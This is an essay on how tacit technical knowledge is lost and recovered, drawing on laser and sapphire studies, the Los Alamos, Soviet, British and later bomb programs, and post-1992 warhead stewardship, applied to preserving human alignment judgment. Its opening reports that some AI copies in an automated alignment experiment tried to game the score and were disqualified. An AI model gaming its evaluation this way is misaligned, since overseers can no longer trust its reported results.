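# Loss and recovery of tacit technical knowledge in nuclear weapons and aerospace, and what it suggests for AI alignment expertise

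## Tacit knowledge, and why it matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. AI systems now do part of that work themselves. In an experiment described in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, two human researchers spent seven days trying to get a strong model to learn well from a much weaker teacher. They closed 23% of the gap between the teacher's performance and the best the strong model could reach. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and brought the figure to 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

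Anthropic had picked a problem with a single numerical score, which most alignment problems lack. Even so, some of the copies tried to game the score, and the researchers had to catch and disqualify those entries. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten alignment failures and has a similar limit. Its results hold for failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. As long as that limit remains, somebody has to choose the research directions and decide which results to believe, even if AI systems do most of the research. If few people are learning to do this now, could a company or a government train them quickly when it needed them?

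Nuclear weapons laboratories and aerospace companies have faced a comparable problem. Some stopped designing warheads, making a particular material or building Moon rockets, and years later tried to start again from their predecessors' drawings and reports. These documents often lacked some of the knowledge needed to do the work, which sociologists of science call tacit knowledge.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

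Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's 1995 article on nuclear weapons, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), gives the definitions that best fit these cases. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store, copy and send to strangers. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put fully into words, and that perhaps nobody could, so people pass it on mainly through shared practice. Their example is riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride cannot say how they do it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi knew of no textbook on it. Parents teach it by showing a child what to do and then letting the child make mistakes.

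The definition covers both knowledge that nobody has written down and knowledge that nobody can write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), the sociologist Harry Collins listed five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on by personal contact. The first is tricks that scientists conceal or that journals have no room to print. The second is details that the expert does not think to mention and the learner does not think to ask about. The third is things a person has to see or feel, and the fourth is habits that matter although neither person has noticed them. The fifth is abilities that people exercise without knowing how, such as speaking their native language grammatically. Only this last kind might be impossible ever to write down, and Collins left open whether it is. As a field matures, its members put much of the rest into manuals. When an organization restarts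 work after a gap, it has to rediscover any detail that is missing from its files if the person who knew it has died, whether or not that detail could have been written down.

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He explained this in terms of attention. A cyclist attends to riding as a whole and relies on many small muscular adjustments without attending to them. The cyclist may ride well with an entirely wrong idea of how balance works. Attending to the parts spoils the performance, as when a player looks at the bat instead of the ball and misses the stroke.

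Polanyi thought that intellectual skills have the same structure, so the idea applies beyond handicraft. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still be unable to use them until a teacher has supervised some practice at the bedside. A taxonomist needs many years to learn to class new insect specimens like an expert. Polanyi argued that instruction works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to bridge what the instructions leave out, and so discovers something the teacher could not say. This was his answer to the objection that teachers do manage to teach such skills and that motion studies can break a skill into its parts. The examples are persuasive, but they don't show how much of a modern technical field works this way.

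### The laser builders

Collins (1974) looked for tacit knowledge in physics laboratories. *The TEA Set* traces how the ability to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that runs at atmospheric pressure, reached seven British laboratories. A Canadian defense laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. The device fit on a bench and cost perhaps £500 to £2,000. Collins interviewed people at each of the British laboratories and at the North American laboratories the technique had come from. The laser suited his study because success was easy to recognize by whether it fired.

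Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, although several groups had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Four of the twelve links on his map involved a person moving for some length of time. One visit was often not enough, and builders who failed after returning home called or traveled again. Collins twice heard of people who had got nowhere trying to learn from a go-between who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Anybody who had built one before, however, could put together the simpler version in a few days.

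In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described one of the details that visitors picked up from laboratories with a working laser. In the circuit, a lead joins a capacitor to the top electrode. The capacitor is big and heavy, so a builder with only the diagram stands it on the bench. This makes the lead too long, so its inductance is too high and the laser does not fire. Builders who had spent time in such a laboratory made a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. This is easy to explain once understood, but at the time even the successful builders did not know which features mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that took this seriously found the machining impossible. But another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to a template, an American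 one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

The laser papers probably make written knowledge look weaker than it is inside a single organization. Collins himself called the field "probably untypically suitable" for his thesis, since it was new and experimental, and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. Scientists also withheld some information deliberately. Their laboratories were competing, early papers served mainly to claim priority, and one scientist admitted to telling the truth but not the whole truth. Engineers who write for their own successors have less reason to hold back. Still, when a later article gave far more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, one American group's first step was to telephone its authors about the tolerances.

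### Four things an organization can lose

Organizations can lose several kinds of knowledge, and the effort needed to recover it depends on the kind. Gorman (2002), in *Types of Knowledge and Their Roles in Technology Transfer*, divided knowledge into information, skills, judgment and wisdom. For organizations that restart old programs, a more useful division is documents, manual skill, judgment, and coordination between specialties.

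Documents are the simplest case. People throw them out or misplace them, and the remedy is to search for them or take the measurements again.

Manual skill is the ability to do with one's hands what the drawing calls for. Collins's sapphire study describes an example. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, rang far longer than Western laboratories could make them ring. Physicists wanted such a material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of fine thread that carries a trace of grease. With too much grease the crystal wobbles, and with too little the thread may stick and slip. No unit exists for the right amount. A group at Glasgow University learned from a Russian visitor how to judge it, and in June 1999 it obtained the first comparable result in the West.

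Judgment is an experienced person's sense of what will work, which results to trust and which deviations matter. When several runs gave the same reading, the Glasgow physicists had tended to accept it after a morning, but their visitor would spend days changing small things before he believed it. He also halved the time spent pumping out the vacuum chamber, because he knew that most runs did not need the best vacuum.

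Making a complicated product also requires coordination. Chemists, machinists and analysts must know what to ask of one another, and the group can lose the ability to make the product even if each of them keeps their own skills. Collins saw this problem on a small scale between pairs of experimenters, where the expert did not realize what the other needed to hear and the other did not know what to ask.

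An archive preserves documents but does much less to preserve manual skill, judgment or coordination among specialists. People can regain manual skill by practicing at the bench. Judgment presumably takes longer, because a person has to work through many cases and learn how they turned out. It is hard to see how specialists could practice coordination without a real project. A closed factory, a bankrupt supplier or a stricter safety rule can also make a restart slow and expensive, but these are not losses of knowledge.

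### How researchers detect tacit knowledge

Researchers have to infer tacit knowledge because they can't read it in a document. One method is to watch and question experts. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, keeping to unclassified matters. But if Polanyi is right, experts are bad at describing the knowledge they rely on. They also have a financial interest in the answer, since employers have more reason to pay specialists whose skill no manual can replace. Watching them work avoids some of these problems, though an observer can easily miss a habit that the experts haven't noticed either.

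The other method is to see whether people who have only the documents fail. This is stronger evidence, but failure has many causes. The Russian visitor had left a crystal in Glasgow after an earlier stay, and the group spent three weeks trying twenty different ways of hanging it without coming near the figure he had given them. The failure looked like a lack of skill until he checked the notebooks in Moscow and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. The laser study has a different weakness. Laboratories did not receive visits at random, and a group with the right contacts may also have had better equipment and staff. Seven laboratories are too few to separate these effects. A failure also does not prove that the documents could never suffice, since Collins conceded that a more persistent group might have reinvented the device. Pinch (2013), who had co-written work with Collins,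 questioned whether some of the examples in Collins's writings on tacit knowledge support the conclusions Collins drew from them.

Both methods are therefore better at showing that something was missing than at showing what it was or how much it mattered.

### Getting a skill back

Explicit knowledge that many people hold in many places will survive almost anything short of social collapse. Skills decay without practice, and they can die out if nobody trains a new generation. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that anyone reviving a lost skill cannot simply copy it, because no complete set of instructions exists. They must go through trial and error much as the first practitioners did, and the work is "not necessarily any easier" the second time. Later in the article, MacKenzie and Spinardi extended this conclusion to the possible "uninvention" of nuclear weapons.

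The word "necessarily" is important because latecomers have advantages. They know that the thing is possible. A physicist told Collins that lining up a helium–neon laser takes so much patience that no one would believe it could work without having heard of one that did. Latecomers may also know roughly how hard the task is, which tells them how long to keep trying. Someone who expected to learn to ride a bicycle in one minute would fall off a few times and conclude that bicycles do not work. People in neighboring fields may also have maintained related skills. How much these advantages help is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for a material, an engine and a design team.

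It can also be hard to know whether a lost skill has been recovered. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the technique of Paleolithic flint knappers. Their flints may look right, but MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that there are limits to what anyone can establish about whether the ancient knappers worked the same way. This may not matter when the product has a clear test. A TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins told Physics Today, so nobody needed to ask whether its builder had acquired the proper skill. Collins found no such test for the gravitational-wave detectors of the early 1970s. Physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything, so they could not use its output to decide who had built one competently.

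Alignment judgment is the ability to choose worthwhile alignment questions and to tell sound results from misleading ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that developers cannot safely put a powerful AI system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so this judgment is closer to the detectors than to the laser. Researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal workings and experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge what the results imply for the system itself.

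People disagree about whether to cultivate this ability now or rebuild it later, and it is hard to measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals. At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, the preferences they held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience, and their agreement does not show that they were right.

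## Copying the first atomic bomb from written plans

An atomic bomb, like the TEA laser, has a clear test, which is whether it explodes. Historians can therefore say when a country first made a working one, and in some cases they know what help the country had from earlier programs. MacKenzie and Spinardi used this record to argue that the world could, in a qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons.

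### The argument for uninvention

Many defense scholars hold that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, because the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this belief "largely wrong" in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), a newspaper summary of their research. They argued that skills die out when nobody practices them, including the skills needed to make nuclear weapons. In their view, if every state stopped designing and building these weapons for about two generations, a state could still build a bomb later, but it would have to reinvent much of the work, even if it had kept the drawings.

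No such pause has happened, so the evidence is indirect. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the wartime history of the Los Alamos laboratory, the programs of other countries, and interviews with American designers, who said that computer codes had not replaced their judgment. They reasoned that if tacit knowledge matters, building a bomb without experienced people should be about as hard as it was for the first program, and an attempted copy may differ from the original.

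Unlike an organization returning to its own old work, a newcomer has no retired staff to telephone and no old equipment to examine. Past attempts at copying are therefore good evidence about what can be done from written plans alone, but weaker evidence about how long recovering lost knowledge takes.

### How Los Alamos outgrew its plan

The physicists who planned the first bomb expected its design to be a small job. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, wrote that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could probably solve the theoretical problems. That fall the experimental physicist John Manley drew up a plan for a laboratory of 43 people, five of them secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged it only slightly. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought putting a bomb together would be easy once the country had enough plutonium,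 so he advised Edward Teller not to join.

Less than three years later, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there rather than at the reactors. Much of the rest came from engineering that had looked trivial. For example, the physicists had expected to buy one major component from the military, but found that nobody made a suitable one. In 1944 they learned that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny early samples, so they had to drop one planned design and move into a branch of physics they knew less well. Their first work on it was too formal and mathematical, and most of the simple physical intuition came from Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist with long experience in the field.

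Knowledge of nuclear physics was clearly not enough to build the bomb, but some of what Los Alamos lacked was ordinary explicit knowledge, such as the properties of reactor plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that the rest might also have been explicit knowledge, from metallurgy and engineering. They thought the history suggested that some of it was tacit, but they called this conclusion tentative because historians of the project had not been asking about tacit knowledge. Programs that started with Los Alamos's results are a better test of whether building a bomb requires tacit knowledge.

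### The Soviet copy

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Nobody in the Soviet project had worked at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, was already developing a bomb with his colleagues, but they decided it would be safer to copy the American one.

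The Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the American original. When Khariton named 70 people for the new design laboratory, he had to explain why he wanted so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. According to Khariton, Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work, and Soviet scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. Engineering seems to have caused the most trouble. In 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer, General N. L. Dukhov, as Khariton's deputy.

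In the Nuclear Museum's *Alex Wellerstein's Interview* (2013), the historian gave a different reason for the repeated experiments. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, suspected that the spies were passing on false information and that his own scientists were lying to him. He put two teams on the same problem without telling either about the other. He also had intelligence material rewritten to look like the work of an unknown Soviet laboratory, then asked the scientists for their opinion of it. Only one or two of them knew where it came from. The rest could hardly take shortcuts based on a design they did not know was proven. A shortage of uranium also slowed the project. According to Wellerstein, the Soviet Union spent most of its time looking for deposits, and then used forced labor to mine ore that an American company would have thought worthless.

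Estimates of how much time the plans saved vary widely. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Fuchs's spying saved the Soviets one to two years, according to a 1950 news report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. If he was right, the project would otherwise have taken five or six years, and the plans saved between a fifth and a third of that. The historian John Earl Haynes argues in the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies* that espionage helped much more, letting the Soviets avoid the Americans' dead ends and use only a fraction of the time, money and manpower. But the Soviet project took longer than the American one, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about time. Wellerstein doubts that the spies saved much time.

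Some of these witnesses had reputations to defend. Khariton and Smirnov wrote *The Khariton version* (1993) to refute the claim that Soviet intelligence, not Soviet physicists, had produced the country's first bomb. Khariton was also MacKenzie and Spinardi's source for the statement that Fuchs's material had saved little experimental work, so that statement deserves some caution.

The Soviet scientists were also unusually well prepared to use the plans. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes a strong prewar tradition in nuclear physics, including Europe's first cyclotron. After 1945 the state put hundreds of institutes, design bureaus and factories to work on the project. A country with fewer physicists and factories would presumably have got less out of the same plans.

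### The British copy

Britain had people with experience of the bomb project as well as written plans. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, in many of the laboratory's divisions. They left their written records behind, as the agreement with the United States required, but afterward they compiled a working manual from memory. Fuchs remembered the most, and he had also kept some papers. Britain hoped the manual would let it duplicate the bomb without repeating the Los Alamos work.

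The British project took five years, from its start in 1947 to its first bomb test in October 1952. A plan from November 1944 had foreseen a postwar atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, covering reactors as well as weapons. By the start of 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff. Over 1,000 of them worked on weapons, more than twice the number once planned for the whole establishment, though most of the growth was outside weapons work.

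The veterans could list the parts of the bomb and explain how it worked, but they knew much less about how to make some of the parts. Los Alamos had divided its work into narrow tasks, and the British had not worked on all of them. Production workers often had to wait for somebody to invent a technique and then practice it until it worked. The staff solved some serious problems only in the last months before the test.

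Some of the delay occurred for reasons other than skill, because other parts of the British government were slow to release trained people and the country had less to spend on producing plutonium. The final bomb differed from the American one partly by choice. The Americans had assembled theirs on the ground, but the British wanted the crew to finish the assembly in flight and changed the design because they worried about an accident during that step. That change met a new safety requirement, so it isn't evidence that the British were unable to copy the American design.

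Britain had veterans and took a year longer than the Soviet Union to copy the bomb, but the Soviet government gave its project far greater priority. Comparing the two projects therefore cannot separate the value of experienced people from the value of money and labor.

### Livermore's failed tests

The Los Alamos and British projects each had to wait for their countries to produce fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that sustains the chain reaction. Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory founded in California in September 1952, could draw on an existing stock. Staff with the right clearances also had access to the diagrams and data from Los Alamos, but most of the staff lacked experience. The core of the first staff was about forty people from Berkeley, roughly half of them physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Relations between the two laboratories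 were tense, which made it hard to work with Los Alamos designers in person.

Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and the laboratory did not have a successful test until March 1955, two and a half years after its founding.

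Dennis, in *The Less Apparent Component* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal, treats the failure of Livermore's first two devices as an excellent example of how hard it is to make a weapon even with full access to the records. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and used a different material in the hope of making weapons smaller. The failures show that the records did not give newcomers the judgment to depart safely from a proven design, but not that the same people would have failed if they had followed it.

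All the foreign nuclear programs that MacKenzie and Spinardi examined seem to have succeeded in their first tests. They admitted that this counts against a strong version of their view. If written and public knowledge had left out something essential that only an experienced person could supply, some of these countries should have failed at the first attempt. Instead, their large staffs found the missing knowledge through years of work before the first test.

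### Plans and equipment without skilled people

Pakistan's case looks like a cleaner test of whether written plans are enough. US officials said China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master it. Dennis, relying on news reports, says China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and he thinks the uranium barely sped up Pakistan's work. If so, a shortage of material cannot explain the whole delay. But all of this evidence comes from officials and journalists describing a secret program.

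Iraq's nuclear weapons program seems to have begun in the mid-1970s, and international inspectors dismantled it after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had plenty of money and computing power, a large trained workforce, the published literature and even some weapons-related software. Companies in at least seven countries sold it specialized equipment that it could not yet make. But one assessment that MacKenzie and Spinardi quoted called its lack of skilled personnel its "nuclear Achilles heel." David Dorn, an American weapons designer, judged the Iraqi designs "all primitive," though each was better than the one before. The Iraqis were evidently learning, but even with the equipment they had bought, they had to learn by trial and error.

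Iraq was short of fissile material as well as skilled people. Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, which left Iraq with a harder route to the material, and by 1991 it had not produced enough for one bomb. Even a perfect design would not have given it a weapon by then. The shortage of skilled people slowed both the design and the production of material, but nobody can say how much of the fifteen years or so it accounts for.

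Some missing knowledge takes little effort to rediscover. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes Iranian engineers who had the materials and instructions for uranium centrifuges but kept losing machines for no obvious reason. They eventually traced the fault to a small habit of the technicians who assembled the parts. By then they had lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work.

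Carrigan also found that successful programs almost never recruited foreigners for important work. In their early years they sent their own scientists abroad, often to civilian nuclear laboratories, and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. This supports the view that people learn such work best from other people. A program with no contact with foreign bomb designers may also have learned a great deal in person from foreign nuclear engineers.

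### What the timings can and cannot show

MacKenzie and Spinardi listed when each program began and when it first tested an atomic bomb and a hydrogen bomb, a more powerful weapon that uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. The table gives the intervals for the five countries on their list that have tested both.

| Country | Help from an earlier bomb program | Years from start to first atomic test | Years from there to first hydrogen bomb test |
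|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 3 (1942–1945) | 7 |
| Soviet Union | Detailed plans | 4 (1945–1949) | 4 |
| Britain | Plans and veterans | 5 (1947–1952) | 5 |
| France | No known plans to copy | 5 (1955–1960) | 8 |
| China | Some Soviet data | About 9 (1955–1964) | 3 |

France took as long as Britain, although it apparently had no design to copy and its scientists in the wartime project had worked on materials, not weapons. These development times don't settle whether plans or veterans saved time, because every program except the American one at Livermore had to produce its own fissile material, which usually cost far more and employed far more people than the design work. Nobody knows how long the design would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The countries also differed in how urgently they wanted a bomb and in how much industry they had. For these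 reasons MacKenzie and Spinardi refused to draw any conclusion of the form "it takes x years to design a nuclear weapon."

As the last column shows, three of the four later countries moved from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had, which fits poorly with a simple version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis. The American designers they interviewed also had more confidence in written theory for this second step. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first nuclear weapon than for later ones. Part of the reason may be that, by the second step, a country already has staff who have built and tested a bomb.

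France also benefited from knowing that the task was possible. Until the British test of 1952, many people in France thought that only a superpower could build an atomic bomb. Two years later the French government committed to building one. Later programs also knew which general approaches had worked, so they could pursue one, whereas the Americans had funded several. This advantage would survive a long pause, since nobody is likely to forget that nuclear weapons are possible.

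Related industries would also preserve some of the skills. Engineers at civilian nuclear plants handle similar materials and do similar calculations, and other military work uses some of the remaining skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi also could not rule out that people willing to take shortcuts might make a crude device fairly quickly. All the well-documented programs had aimed at a better device, as a first step toward a larger arsenal.

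After these concessions, the thesis is more modest than the word "uninvention" suggests. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down. In a world without nuclear weapons, a state that wanted them again would need enough time and people that other states might notice. Dennis similarly called missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The record supports this weaker claim fairly well, but it does not show how many of the years went to recovering skills.

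### The Nth Country Experiment

A 1960s experiment at Livermore seems to suggest the opposite. American officials worried about how many more countries might get the bomb, and called the next, unknown one the "Nth country." In 1964 the laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon from published sources alone. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. All three had earned their doctorates in 1964, and none had training in the relevant specialties.

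Under the rules described in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), the physicists could ask the laboratory's staff for calculations and experiments, but these too had to rely on published information and techniques. The committee in charge communicated with the physicists only in writing, because an experienced designer's raised eyebrow could have given something away. In April 1967 the committee gave the physicists a party, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club." The work had taken about three person-years, almost half of it spent on the final report and other documentation.

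Livermore regarded the experiment as a success. Robert Fulton, a State Department official, told colleagues in *Briefing on Nth Country Study* that the three had produced a workable design part-time. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtained the declassified papers, the weapons designer James Frank told the three that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang," of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

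Wellerstein is more skeptical. In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), he points out that censors removed most of the laboratory's evaluation and that the remaining fragments are unfavorable. Livermore's detailed calculations differed from some of the physicists' figures, and the reviewers thought the physicists' confidence about the size of the explosion was unwarranted. Wellerstein concluded that there was no evidence the design was a success. The 1969 report, which became public later, weakens this conclusion a little, because Frank states in it that the experiment succeeded. But Frank was speaking for the laboratory that ran the experiment, and the technical grounds for his verdict are still secret.

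Even on the favorable reading, the three physicists produced only a design on paper. The rules excluded fissile material production, engineering and fabrication, and the physicists assumed that their imaginary country had the factories and workshops it needed. They also had Livermore's staff to run their calculations and experiments. The staff had to keep to published techniques, but they had experience with this kind of work that a new country's staff might lack. Frank placed the three physicists in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

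Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes from the experiment that the limiting factor was access to fissile material, not scientific know-how. This is plausible for the design on paper. Three able newcomers got a long way using published sources, though they had the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work and had two decades of new literature to read. But the experiment did not include manufacture, so it cannot show that manufacturing skill is unimportant.

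The result fits surprisingly well with Oppenheimer's 1942 estimate that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Three people in the 1960s may have come close, with the help of what others had since published. Most of the 3,000 people at Los Alamos were there for other reasons, and the Soviet and British projects also met most of their difficulties in engineering and production. Frank did not think a country could get a bomb simply by stealing the blueprints. He told his audiences that most technical people would consider the transfer of "knowledge and understanding" much more difficult, and at least as important to success.

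## American warhead designers after nuclear testing stopped

Los Alamos scientists conducted the last American nuclear test, called Divider, under the Nevada desert on September 23, 1992. After that, the laboratory had to maintain the weapons in the stockpile instead of designing new ones, as Martz recounts in *Without Testing* (2014).

The American laboratories were much better placed than the newcomers who had tried to copy the first bomb. They kept their drawings, their test data, many of their experienced staff and, before long, a large budget. But they could no longer check their computer simulations against new nuclear tests, so the skill most at risk was the designers' judgment about when to trust a simulation. This makes it the historical case closest to alignment research.

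### What the designers thought a computer could not do

When MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed laboratory staff around 1990, they had some reason to expect that tacit knowledge no longer mattered much. Weapon design had become routine, and some staff even found it dull. Designers simulated nuclear explosions with large programs the laboratories called codes, which typically had between 100,000 and a million lines. They had always had some of the world's fastest computers to run them.

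Although the physics in the codes was well established, the designers said they could not predict an explosion from basic physics alone. One said they could not write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them. Another thought the codes explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. The designers had the most trouble with the first stage of a two-stage warhead. If it released too little energy, the second stage might not ignite, and the explosion would be many times weaker than planned.

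Designers therefore adjusted their codes to fit the results of tests. They did not use a new code until it reproduced the results of earlier tests, and they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy came within 25% of it. Sometimes nobody could explain why the energy fell well short of the prediction, or why a code had predicted it correctly.

A successful test could not show whether the code was right, because it mainly measured the combined effect of everything that happened in a very short time. Designers could not put instruments where they most wanted them, because the device would not have worked with them there. Several models could fit the same total, and each might be badly wrong in other circumstances. One designer said that nobody knew what those circumstances were, "and so you're vulnerable." Between 10% and 30% of American tests were meant to improve designers'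 understanding of what happened inside the device, not to try out a weapon.

Designers used judgment to deal with what the codes and tests left uncertain. They had a feel for which parts of a code to trust, and for how age, temperature or a manufacturing flaw would affect a weapon. In the late 1980s, for example, the factories sent Livermore 150 to 200 reports a month for each weapon system, asking whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. Throwing away or fully testing every such part would have cost far too much, so a designer had to decide whether the flaw mattered.

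This judgment took a long time to acquire. Interviewees said that a new designer, even one with the right background in physics, needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy. One designer had tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook and failed, explaining, "It's too dynamic." The remark doesn't establish that the knowledge could never be written down, because it could mean that the field was changing too fast for a book to keep up.

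Designers also made judgments collectively. Younger designers took their simulations to senior colleagues who had been through tests, and no design went into production without extensive peer review. One designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a test, and that some men had cried at the reaction to theirs.

### Whether the designers were defending their jobs

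The designers had an interest in saying this. The laboratories had opposed a comprehensive test ban for years, arguing that nobody could vouch for aging weapons without testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that some of the testimony was part of that campaign, and that some might have been an attempt by an elite to justify itself when its work was under threat. They added that American designers had mostly worked on light, compact weapons whose performance was very sensitive to small changes. Simpler, heavier weapons tolerate such changes better, so designing them takes less judgment.

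They turned to the record of other countries' programs for evidence that did not depend on the designers' word. But that record mostly concerns the engineering and manufacture of first bombs, so it is little help in determining whether an experienced designer's judgment is better than a modern code's predictions.

Better support comes from Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer who disagreed with the laboratories about testing but agreed that designers' judgment mattered. He was Livermore's one public dissenter on the test ban, according to Gusterson's essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*. In a report for Congress, Kidder argued that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without tests if it remanufactured them as they aged and relied on the judgment of experienced designers.

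### An earlier pause

The laboratories had stopped testing once before, during a three-year voluntary moratorium that began in 1958. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people relied on the codes more during those years and believed them more. Some senior staff left toward the end, and the young people who remained believed the codes most. After the moratorium, the laboratories ran an underground test to check how aging affected their weapons. It showed that they had severely underestimated the effects, which put many weapons in the stockpile in doubt.

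The people who told this story may have wanted testing to continue, which is a reason to doubt their opinion of their own judgment, but the test result is harder to dismiss. The episode also shows how quickly overconfidence can develop. In three years people had become less inclined to doubt their codes, though they still knew how to write and run them. The interviewees thought the laboratories now understood that particular aging problem, but they also said that the weapons of that time had been more forgiving than modern ones.

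In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired members to discuss its future, and several of them worried about the certification of untested weapons. One said there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons," especially if the designs were their own or they wanted to please somebody in Washington. Another view was that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons, and the record of the meeting contains no objection.

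### What replaced testing

The law that stopped testing in 1992 allowed up to fifteen more tests, to prepare the stockpile for a permanent ban. Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, worried that these would lead back to regular testing. In May 1993 she called the laboratory directors to Washington for two days to argue for the tests against three physicists who favored a ban, including Kidder. Gusterson interviewed ten people who were there. Their accounts differ, but all agree that the directors did badly. On the second afternoon, one director said that the laboratories could keep the stockpile reliable without tests if they got as much money for not testing as they had for testing.

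The program that followed is called stockpile stewardship. Its budget began at $4.5 billion a year and had passed $8 billion by about 2015. The laboratories bought some of the world's most powerful supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions. Livermore built the National Ignition Facility, the most powerful laser in the world, and Los Alamos built a machine for studying how a weapon implodes. In Nevada, scientists also carry out underground plutonium experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, some of the people who developed the new methods, such as Merri Wood-Schultz and Joyce Guzik, had earlier worked on nuclear tests.

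The laboratories also have to watch for aging, which was a smaller problem during the Cold War. As McNamara explains in *Representing Time* (2002), the military used to retire most warheads after 15 to 20 years, so the average age of the stockpile never passed 15. Now staff inspect the remaining warheads and test non-nuclear parts, some to destruction. When parts wear out, a life extension program refurbishes that type of warhead to keep it in service for decades longer. Every year the laboratories must certify that each type is still safe and reliable, and they depend on designers and engineers to judge whether the changes in it matter.

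Kidder and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the weapons programs, objected to this arrangement. They wanted the United States to replace old weapons with identical copies of tested designs, which is closer to what Russia does. Under stewardship, each refurbishment changes the weapons a little, and the country has to trust the people who say the changes are harmless.

Exact copies may not have been possible either. One laboratory source quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted that the documents had never been exact enough to guarantee that a factory could repeat its own work. Suppliers close, new safety rules forbid old materials, and people in the plants fill gaps in the specifications from experience. Fogbank, the subject of the next section, is a well-known example. Kidder's plan would have depended less on designers' judgment and more on factory workers' skills.

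### Training designers without tests

Before testing stopped, the program of designing and testing devices at Los Alamos also trained newcomers. A single test could take from six months to five years to prepare, and several were always under way at once. McNamara, an anthropologist at the laboratory, describes how beginners learned by taking part, and how their senior colleagues confirmed their own knowledge by pushing designs slightly beyond what they were sure of. This training continued because the country kept replacing its weapons.

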